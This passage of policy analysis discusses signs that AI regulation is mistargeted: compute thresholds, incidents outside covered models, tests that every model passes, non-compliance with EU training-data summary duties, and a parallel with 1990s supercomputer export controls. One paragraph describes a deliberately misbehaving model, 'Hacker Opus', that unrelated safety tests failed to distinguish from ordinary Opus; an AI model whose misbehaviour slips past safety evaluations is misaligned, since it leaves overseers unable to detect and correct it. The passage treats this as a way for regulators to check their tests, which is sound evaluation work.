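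Growth in the number of covered models suggests that a threshold is too low only if the number of dangerous models doesn't grow with it. The US threshold of 10²⁶ operations covered no model on the market when President Biden adopted it in 2023. According to Maldonado, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025, and the projection for 2030 is over 200 models. The regulator should compare that growth with its test results. If 5 of the first 10 covered models were dangerous and only 5 of 200 are dangerous later, the threshold is too low, but if 100 of the 200 are dangerous, it is still appropriate.

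Incidents involving models outside the rules suggest a gap in the criteria for which models are covered. The Hugging Face breach is a documented case, since rules on release didn't cover the research prototype involved. Changing the compute threshold wouldn't have closed that gap. For each incident, the regulator should ask which layer of regulation should have caught it, and whether the model fell below the compute threshold, passed a poor test or was at a stage the law didn't cover.

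If every model passes a test, the models may be safe or the test may be useless. A regulator can find out which by also testing a model that its developer has deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic's Hacker Opus is such a model, and safety tests unrelated to hacking or grading did not distinguish it from ordinary Opus.

Widespread failure to comply is another sign of a bad target, though it may instead reflect weak enforcement. Mondaq reports that in August 2026 the European Commission wrote to more than 30 AI companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. The letters don't establish that these companies broke the rules, and the Commission allows providers until August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into line. But if many companies still haven't published summaries after that date, the duty is either too vague or too easy to ignore.

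If most models above a threshold become harmless while the incidents come from models below it, the regulator needs a different measure, because raising the threshold would miss more dangerous models and lowering it would cover more harmless ones. American export controls on supercomputers also came to need a different measure. In the 1990s and early 2000s, they defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. The Institute for Law & AI recounts that ordinary commercial computers soon met that definition, and the Clinton administration had to revise the number repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.
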